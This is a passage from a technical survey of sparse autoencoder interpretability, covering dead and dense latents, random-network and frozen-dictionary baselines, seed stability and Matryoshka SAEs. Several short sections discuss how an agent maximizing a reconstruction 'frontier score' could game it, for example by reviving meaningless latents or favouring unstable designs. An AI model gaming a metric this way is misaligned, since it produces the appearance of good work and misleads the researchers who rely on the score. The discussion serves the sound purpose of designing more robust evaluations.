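Many of these latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely to count as alive. Even the rarest feature in the data should occur about 500 times in a million samples, so these latents can't represent very rare features, as such latents might in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima.

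The auxiliary loss was part of the reason Matryoshka SAEs had dead latents. It trained every dead latent on the small error left by the whole dictionary, but latents in the smallest nested part have to help reduce a much larger error. Giving each part its own auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them.

### Is a revived latent meaningful?

AuxK trains dead latents to predict the leftover error, which may come partly from features the dictionary lacks and partly from noise. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on Gaussian noise, which contains no features, and the error still fell as they widened the dictionary. It fell roughly as width to the power −0.04, much more slowly than on GPT-2's activations, where the exponent was about −0.26. So a revived latent can improve reconstruction a little without representing a feature.

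The best evidence that revived latents are useful comes from the Matryoshka SAEs in *SynthSAEBench*. The separate auxiliary losses left fewer dead latents and made the dictionary match the true features better, especially at low L0, where most of the dead latents had been. But this doesn't show how good the revived latents were individually, since the change could also have improved the other latents.

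Having no dead latents doesn't show that a dictionary is good. Matching pursuit SAEs never had dead latents on the same benchmark, yet their latents matched the true features poorly. If the number of dead latents were part of an agent's reward, the agent could also game it easily, because a latent counts as alive even if it fires on only one arbitrary token in every few million.

### How a low L0 allows dense latents

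Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a workshop paper, uses the same threshold. For comparison, an average latent fires on 0.6% of tokens in an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100. Gao and colleagues average how often the n densest latents fire, where n is the number of dimensions in the activation, instead of using a threshold.

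A low L0 doesn't prevent dense latents, because L0 is just the sum of how often each latent fires. If latent $i$ fires on a share $p_i$ of tokens, then

$$L0 = \sum_i p_i$$

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents and an L0 of 50. Every latent could fire on 0.5% of tokens, or 50 latents could fire on 40% of tokens each and the other 9,950 on about 0.3% each. The firing rates add up to about 50 in both cases.

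At a fixed width, dense latents can even improve the frontier score. Suppose a latent's direction is perpendicular to the others, and it fires on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens with typical strength $s$. It then lowers the average squared error by about $p_i s^2$ and adds $p_i$ to L0, so the benefit per unit of L0 is about $s^2$ regardless of how often it fires. One latent that fires on 20% of tokens gives the same error reduction at the same L0 as twenty that fire on 1% each at the same strength, and it leaves nineteen dictionary entries free for other uses.

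This effect is strongest when L0 is close to the number of dimensions. An SAE can then do well by learning the directions along which the activations vary most and using them on almost every token. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and Gao and colleagues saw many dense latents in SAEs trained on them, beginning at about $k = 256$ and especially at $k = 512$. The latents at $k = 512$ also seemed noticeably less interpretable.

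### Dense latents as a training fault

Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in several GPT-2 SAEs and found that the same ones recurred. The two densest tracked position, with one firing more toward the end of the text and the other toward the beginning. Another fired most strongly on repetitive sequences, such as lists of dates, but a random sample of its activations showed no apparent pattern. Some dense latents had a partner with almost exactly the opposite decoder direction, and the less dense of the two never seemed interpretable. Gao and colleagues suspected an optimization failure in which the less dense latent cancels the other's mistaken activations.

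Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to remove dense latents by changing the sparsity penalty of JumpReLU SAEs. The usual penalty is proportional to L0. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, which we can write as

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i \left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the extra term raises the penalty by 10% for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens and makes it five times as large for one that fires on 40%. The penalty does not use the squared frequency alone, because that would also have discouraged very rare latents by pushing all frequencies toward the average.

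In tests on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B, the penalty removed most dense latents and hardly changed how often the others fired. Reconstruction error at a given L0 was slightly higher than with the usual penalty, but the SAEs still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

It is less clear whether the latents became more interpretable. Smith and colleagues used an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written explanation. The plain average over latents showed no clear pattern. They argue that this average is misleading, because an SAE could use most of its latents to encode two-word phrases and do all the real reconstruction with a few thousand uninterpretable dense ones. When they weighted each latent by how often it fires, the new penalty tended to score higher than the usual one, but Gated SAEs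 scored best at low L0.

Smith and colleagues also worried that the penalty might cause a dense latent to split into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. The formula does give such a split a lower penalty. With $p_0 = 0.1$, and leaving out the factor $\lambda$, the penalty is 2.0 for a latent that fires on 40% of tokens, but only 0.8 in total for four latents that fire on 10% each. If exactly one of the four fires on each token where the original latent fired, L0 and the reconstruction stay the same.

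A commenter objected that dense latents might be the axes of a space the model always uses. Splitting them would then make the dictionary's latents match the model's own features less closely, even if interpretability scores improved. One of the researchers agreed that something like this was plausible and said they had published the penalty as an idea to build on rather than as a better method.

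### Dense latents as features of the model

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, meaning all the directions that combinations of those latents can produce. They removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents.

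The new SAE had almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have reappeared in the remaining directions.

Longer training did not remove dense latents either. Their number stopped changing within about the first 100,000 steps. They are therefore not a temporary stage of training, but they could still result from a lasting flaw in the training objective.

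Sun and colleagues also found that dense latents usually come in antipodal pairs, with nearly opposite directions in both the encoder and the decoder. They measured this with the score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

which is close to 1 when both cosines are close to −1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

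Such pairs make sense because a latent's value can't be negative. If activations vary in both directions along a line, one latent can represent the positive side and another the negative side. The two should then never fire together, and the workshop paper reports that most pairs never do. This counts against Gao and colleagues' explanation, because one latent can cancel another only if both fire on the same token.

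The dense subspace is also similar across nearby layers. Sun and colleagues compared SAEs trained separately on different layers of Gemma and found one shared subspace in layers 0 to 4 and another in layers 10 to 22. Randomly chosen non-dense latents showed no such overlap. Separate training runs are unlikely to arrive at the same subspace by accident.

### What the ablation cannot show

The ablation shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, which need not be a dense feature. Suppose 100 independent features each occur on 2% of tokens and all have a component along the same direction. At least one of them would be present on about 87% of tokens, so a latent for the shared direction could be dense even though every feature is sparse. Removing the direction would remove the dense latent, as in the experiment. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy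 mixtures of sparse features.

Even if the subspace does contain dense features, individual latents may not correspond to them. If two features are present on every token, an SAE can represent them with two latents along their true directions or along other directions in the same plane. Both options can reconstruct equally well with the same L0, so sparsity doesn't favor the correct one. As this would predict, the workshop paper found that SAEs with different random starting weights learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it.

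The ablation also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To show that, we need to know what the latents track and what happens when we change them.

### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using automated tests:

| Class | What the latents track | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | mostly early layers, but position in the text throughout |
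| Context-binding | the current topic, which differs from text to text | middle layers |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | last layers |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | dense only in the final layer |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | early layers |
| Principal component | the direction along which activations vary most | one pair in each of most layers |

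At layer 25, 40% of the dense latents were nullspace latents and 20% were alphabet latents. There were 21 alphabet latents, so the SAE had about 105 dense latents. They are less than 1% of the dictionary, but because each fires on at least 10% of tokens, together they add at least 10 to L0. Across all layers, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents.

The nullspace latents provide some of the best evidence that the model uses dense signals. Their directions barely affect the scores for possible next tokens directly, but the model rescales the activation according to its length before computing those scores. A large component in a nullspace direction therefore shrinks everything else and makes the model less certain about the next token. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one such latent, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much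 smaller when they kept the rescaling fixed, as we would expect if the latent works through the rescaling. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on certainty.

Context-binding latents don't seem to have a fixed meaning. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent or the other while the model continued a text, then used a language model to judge which of the two topics the continuation resembled. The judge rated 4% of cases unclear when it was given examples of the topics from the same text, and 71% when the examples came from other texts. The latents may act as temporary labels for whatever a text is about, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out that they represent something general that is hard to describe.

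The principal-component class is small, which is evidence against the explanation that dense latents simply cover the directions of greatest variance. Usually one pair matched the first principal component, and the other dense latents did not lie mainly in the top five components. The variance explanation may still be right for SAEs with a very high L0, such as the GPT-2 SAEs with $k = 512$.

The two views of dense latents are partly compatible. Some dense latents reflect signals that the model uses on most tokens, and a penalty on frequency would damage or split them. Others may be mixtures that a better SAE would separate. The penalty depends only on how often a latent fires, so it applies to both kinds. Sun and colleagues suggest giving dense subspaces a separate part of the SAE so that they aren't forced into a sparse form.

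### Dead latents, dense latents and the frontier score

At a fixed width, dead latents worsen the frontier score because they waste capacity and raise the error. An agent maximizing the score therefore has a reason to revive them, but not to make them meaningful. The score does not penalize dense latents and often improves with them, since they can lower the error at the same L0. The agent would have no reason to check whether its dense latents represent anything in the model, or to adopt the frequency penalty, which made reconstruction slightly worse.

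## Random networks and random dictionaries with similar scores

An SAE can score well even when its dictionary reflects little that the model has learned. To check for this, researchers randomize one part of the experiment and see how far the scores fall. They have randomized the model, fixed parts of the SAE at random values, and retrained the SAE from different random starting weights.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

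Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each token enters such a model as a fixed vector, its embedding. For each size, they compared five versions of the model:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
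|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomized, with embeddings | random | random |
| Re-randomized, without embeddings | trained | random |
| Step 0 | as before training | as before training |
| Noise control | new noise each time a token occurs | trained |

The re-randomized versions used random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. In the noise control, a word had a different representation each time it appeared, so the activations carried no information about the text.

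The TopK SAEs had $k = 32$ and 64 latents per dimension. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used only that explanation to judge whether the tokens on which the latent fires had been marked correctly. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect judgment.

The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control on reconstruction and auto-interpretability. In Pythia-6.9B, the auto-interpretability scores of the trained and random models overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. The re-randomized versions resembled the trained model more than the step-0 version did, perhaps because they kept the typical size of the trained weights.

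The random versions of the smallest models had relatively low auto-interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because latents are less specific in narrower SAEs. The widths fit this explanation. The SAE for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144, enough for several per token.

Loss recovered is meaningful only for the trained model, so it can't be used to compare that model with a random one. A random model predicts text very poorly with either the original or the reconstructed activations.

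### Latents for single tokens

The latents themselves differed. One latent from the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B fires on the word "trainers". Its top examples include tennis trainers, devices for practicing medical tasks, and Asics shoes. This makes sense if it tracks the token rather than any of its meanings. Another latent, from a re-randomized version, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its automatic explanation is that it fires on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

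To measure how specific a latent is to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation in its top examples that falls on token $t$. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1.

In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Auto-interpretability in the random models also tended to fall as entropy rose, that is, as a latent fired on more kinds of token, whereas some latents in the trained models fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

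An average auto-interpretability score hides this difference because single-token latents are easy to explain in any model. The score can also fail to distinguish a poor SAE from a better one. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only two latents per dimension and $k = 4$. These SAEs had clearly worse explained variance than the standard SAEs but similar auto-interpretability scores.

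Entropy would not be a safe replacement, though. The noise control had consistently high entropy, and its latents were the hardest to explain.

### Why a random network has sparse structure

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that text already has sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Suppose that an input $x$ combines a few features from a dictionary $D$, with strengths $z$ and some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

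$$Wx = W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The result has the same sparse strengths $z$ but a new dictionary $WD$, so an SAE can still find sparse structure even though the network has learned nothing.

This argument covers only multiplication by a matrix, but transformers also contain nonlinear steps. The other hypothesis is that these steps make activations sparser or even create sparse structure. To test it, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, along with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They passed both through a small random network and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. On the inputs, the SAEs needed codes that were much less sparse for the noise than for the structured data to reach the same explained variance, but on the outputs the difference was small. GloVe word vectors also became easier to encode sparsely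 after passing through a random network.

They leave open which effect matters more in random transformers. The noise control is some evidence against the second, since its reconstruction error tended to grow from layer to layer instead of shrinking. But the control used trained weights, and random weights might treat noise differently.

### Tests that separated trained and random models

Bricken and colleagues had already compared their one-layer transformer with a version in which they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix. The SAE for the shuffled model found many single-token latents, such as "span" and "nature". Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations for these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone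 does. This agrees with the low scores that Heap and colleagues found for small random models.

A 2024 study of chess models by Adam Karvonen and others also found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because sparse structure in text already lines up with concepts. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the record of a game.

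An SAE may also be describing a random network correctly. Heap and colleagues point out that such a network still performs a simple computation, which may preserve or amplify the structure of its input. If so, latents for single tokens accurately describe what the network does. The SAE would then not be at fault, but a high score would still not show that it had found anything the model learned.

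Bricken and colleagues describe a better test, which is to change a latent and check whether the model's predictions change in the way the latent's explanation suggests. An SAE learns from activations alone, with no information about how later parts of the model use them, so correlations in the text can't account for a match. A random model would fail this test because it has no sensible predictions to change.

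### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
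- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In the reported results, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

The interpretability metric is again an auto-interpretability score, here the share of texts that the language model judges correctly. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit that changes Paris's country to Japan should not change the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

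The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

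The frozen decoder is good at probing but bad at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder is the reverse. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Guessing gives a probing score of 0.5, so the trained SAE is 0.22 above chance and the soft-frozen decoder is only 0.16 above.

The reconstruction gap is larger than it may appear from the explained variances. The soft-frozen SAE leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8% for the trained one, so its error is about 45% higher. The frozen decoder's error is almost three times the trained SAE's, even though Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance was only 0.430.

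A large random dictionary can reach that figure because it offers many directions to choose from. For a random vector in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's activations, the best of 73,728 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the vector and accounts for 0.8% of its squared length. If each of 160 successive choices accounted for the same share of what was left, together they would account for about 70% of the squared length. An SAE has to choose all its latents in one step, which probably explains why the real figure is lower.

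### How much the baselines match

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen SAEs 30 times on each measure, across both models, several layers and two ways of drawing the random directions. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so the remaining comparisons may include real differences that were too small to detect.

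The gap can also be wider than in the headline figures. At layer 19 of Gemma, a trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.813 on probing, and the best baseline scored 0.736. Editing scores at that layer were all between 0.49 and 0.51, but we can't conclude much about random dictionaries from this. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact and fail on the target, and even the trained SAE did barely better than that.

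Interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so freezing the encoder is the stricter test for these two measures. The SAE with a frozen encoder did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88. It still scored 0.638 on probing, even though its encoder directions were random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

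### How random a soft-frozen dictionary is

A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any perpendicular direction, both of length 1, the latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature. $u$ can therefore be a feature, which gives the latent a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, far higher than the cosine between two random directions. So the dictionary contains a lot of learned information.

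Korznikov and colleagues argue that the dictionary can't align with the model's features. They calculate that a given feature has less than a 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within the allowed range of any latent. This rules out a close match, but a latent and a feature could still have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

Stricter limits provide better evidence for their view. If a latent's decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction. Under this limit, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. These two scores evidently depend little on how closely a decoder direction can match a feature.

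An observation about ordinary training motivated the soft-frozen design. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, when most decoder directions had hardly moved, and ended at 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues therefore hypothesize that much of an SAE's reconstruction score comes from learning how to use directions that are still mostly random, but they have not confirmed the mechanism.

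### Recovering known features

In real models, nobody can check a dictionary against the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present per input. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. BatchTopK did find every feature at the correct L0 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50-feature data, but those features were perpendicular, while 3,200 features in 100 dimensions overlap heavily.

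In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

The missing features matter less for reconstruction than these percentages suggest. With the frequencies used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. TopK's latents therefore covered far more of what was in the data, yet TopK surprisingly had no clear advantage in explained variance.

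The earlier calculation with random directions may explain this. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically accounts for about 12% of a vector's squared length, and 20 successive choices could account for about 90%. An explained variance of 71% is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. This problem may be less severe in real models. Both this dictionary and the one for Gemma have 32 latents per dimension, but this one has 20 active latents for 100 dimensions (20%), while Gemma's has 160 for 2,304 (about 7%).

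Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which allows fewer alternative solutions. This advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of other designs. The features in their data were uncorrelated, so hedging between correlated features can't explain the failures.

Reconstruction was more informative when they repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated. They measured the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent:

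| Design, with $k = 20$ | Explained variance | Match with true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Here, SAEs that reconstructed better also had better dictionaries. This relationship is not reliable, however, because matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well on the same benchmark but have poor latents.

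### SAEs that differ only in their seed

If an SAE finds features that belong to the model, training it again should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training SAEs on the same model and the same data, in the same order, and changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired each latent in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs that maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

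Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

These figures are far below the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high agreement used smaller SAEs with ReLU encoders. In their own tests, SAEs with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs. Agreement fell as they widened the dictionary or raised $k$, and rose with longer training.

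Peng and colleagues found the same effect of width in SAEs for a text-embedding model. The share of matching latents fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the widest SAE also had a larger $k$.

Shared latents had better explanations on average, but some latents without a counterpart also scored well. For example, one latent that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had an explanation score of 0.865, although its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any one SAE probably misses many interpretable latents, and that its dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features.

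### What changes between seeds

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About half of the latents were stable and a tenth unstable. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter criterion that also compares encoders, so their percentages are not comparable with these.

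Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Explanations of unstable latents also tended to be about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable latents more often tracked phrases or grammatical roles.

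Together, the unstable latents covered a similar subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using synthetic data with 80 features whose directions were spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a typical latent for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs found the same plane but divided it up differently, much as Sun and colleagues' workshop paper found for dense latents.

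This does not show that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has the same cause. Runs would also differ if the dictionary were too small for all the features and each run represented a different selection of the rare ones. More training reduced the instability, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### Stability as a check

Comparing SAEs across seeds also separates trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, few latents were stable, even though many still had high auto-interpretability scores. This is a little surprising if those latents track single tokens, because the tokens are the same in every run. The latents may differ between runs because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. An SAE with 16,384 latents has to leave out most of them, and each run may leave out different ones.

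The check should also detect a soft-frozen dictionary. If two latents with different random starting directions turn as far as they can toward the same feature, their cosine with each other is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, below the usual threshold of 0.7. The check only works if the starting directions differ. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs, a design meant to be more stable, owed their apparent stability to a shared initialization. Paulo and Belrose likewise learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

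Stability across seeds can rise for reasons other than better latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a small penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained alive at $k = 40$, so the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

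The remaining latents were also more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Among latents with a valid explanation, steering success rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, while average auto-interpretability hardly changed. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a smaller SAE without the penalty to test this.

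Gerasimov and colleagues found a way to increase stability with little loss of reconstruction. They collected latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the latents that had reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But this method requires several full training runs to produce one dictionary.

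### Using random baselines

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely testing SAEs on randomized models. Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone introducing a new SAE design train the three frozen baselines with the same data and settings, and report the gap on each measure separately. Each SAE in their experiments took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so running the baselines is practical for an SAE of that size, though repeating them with several seeds multiplies the compute time.

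The gap between a trained SAE's score and a baseline's is more informative than the raw score. A probing score of 0.72 is less impressive if an SAE with random decoder directions gets 0.69. But beating the baselines shows only that learning the frozen part helped. An SAE with absorbed or mixed latents could still beat them easily, because those defects come from training and often improve reconstruction.

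### Random baselines and the frontier score

Among SAEs of the same design, random directions worsen the frontier score, so an agent maximizing it would have a reason to train the whole dictionary. But the score can fail to reveal random directions when the designs differ. For example, the soft-frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues explained about as much variance as fully trained ReLU SAEs. The score also does not reward finding the same latents with every seed, and it can favor the less stable design. In tests by Gerasimov and colleagues, an agent maximizing the score would choose a TopK SAE with 64 active latents over a ReLU SAE with 62, because the TopK SAE explained 89% of the variance and the ReLU SAE explained 83%. However, only 52% of the TopK SAE's latents were stable, compared with 81% of the ReLU SAE's.

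## Architectures that accept worse reconstruction for cleaner latents

If absorption and composition help an SAE score well, a design that prevents them should reconstruct somewhat worse at the same L0 and width. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its analysis, a general feature and a more specific one can't both keep their own latents in an optimal sparse dictionary. Absorption makes the pair stable because the two latents then never fire together. An agent that compares designs by frontier score will keep a fix for these problems only if it doesn't noticeably worsen that score.

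### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required the beginning of the list to work without the rest. In their main experiment, one training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 values, and BatchTopK selects the active latents as usual.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone.
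3. It does the same with the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and finally with all of them.
4. The loss adds up the five squared errors.

If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of five sizes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

where the last term is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. Early latents take part in all five reconstructions, so they do best by representing broad, common features.

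To see why this discourages absorption, suppose that the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048, the "short" latent is among the last, and both features have strength 1. If the S latent stops firing on "short", the four smaller reconstructions lose the S feature, and each of their errors rises by 1. In an ordinary SAE, full absorption would not increase the error and would free a slot for another latent. In the Matryoshka SAE, absorption lowers the summed errors only if the latent that takes the free slot reduces them by more than 4.

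Bussmann and colleagues saw the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the female-words latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general female-words latent that still fired on both names.

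They then compared designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with the same width, training data and hyperparameters. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, so its error was about 7% higher.

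On 35 classification tasks that used only the best latent, Matryoshka SAEs also beat BatchTopK at every L0 and all the other designs at low L0. Most measures of their quality improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas other designs often got worse.

Results on synthetic data are less favorable. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* with $k = 100$, the Matryoshka SAE explained less variance than BatchTopK (0.840 against 0.891) and also matched the true features less well (0.375 against 0.489). So giving up reconstruction does not guarantee a better dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting also does not ensure that separate training runs find the same latents.

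### Exchanging absorption for hedging

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so their latents are prone to hedging. The innermost level of Bussmann and colleagues' SAE has only 2,048 latents.

In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues noticed that the two defects push a general latent's encoder in opposite directions. Absorption adds a negative amount of the specific feature, and hedging adds a positive amount. They therefore gave each level a weight $\beta_m$, so that the two effects could cancel:

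$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

With all weights at 1, this is the standard Matryoshka SAE. With every weight at 0 except the outermost, it is an ordinary SAE.

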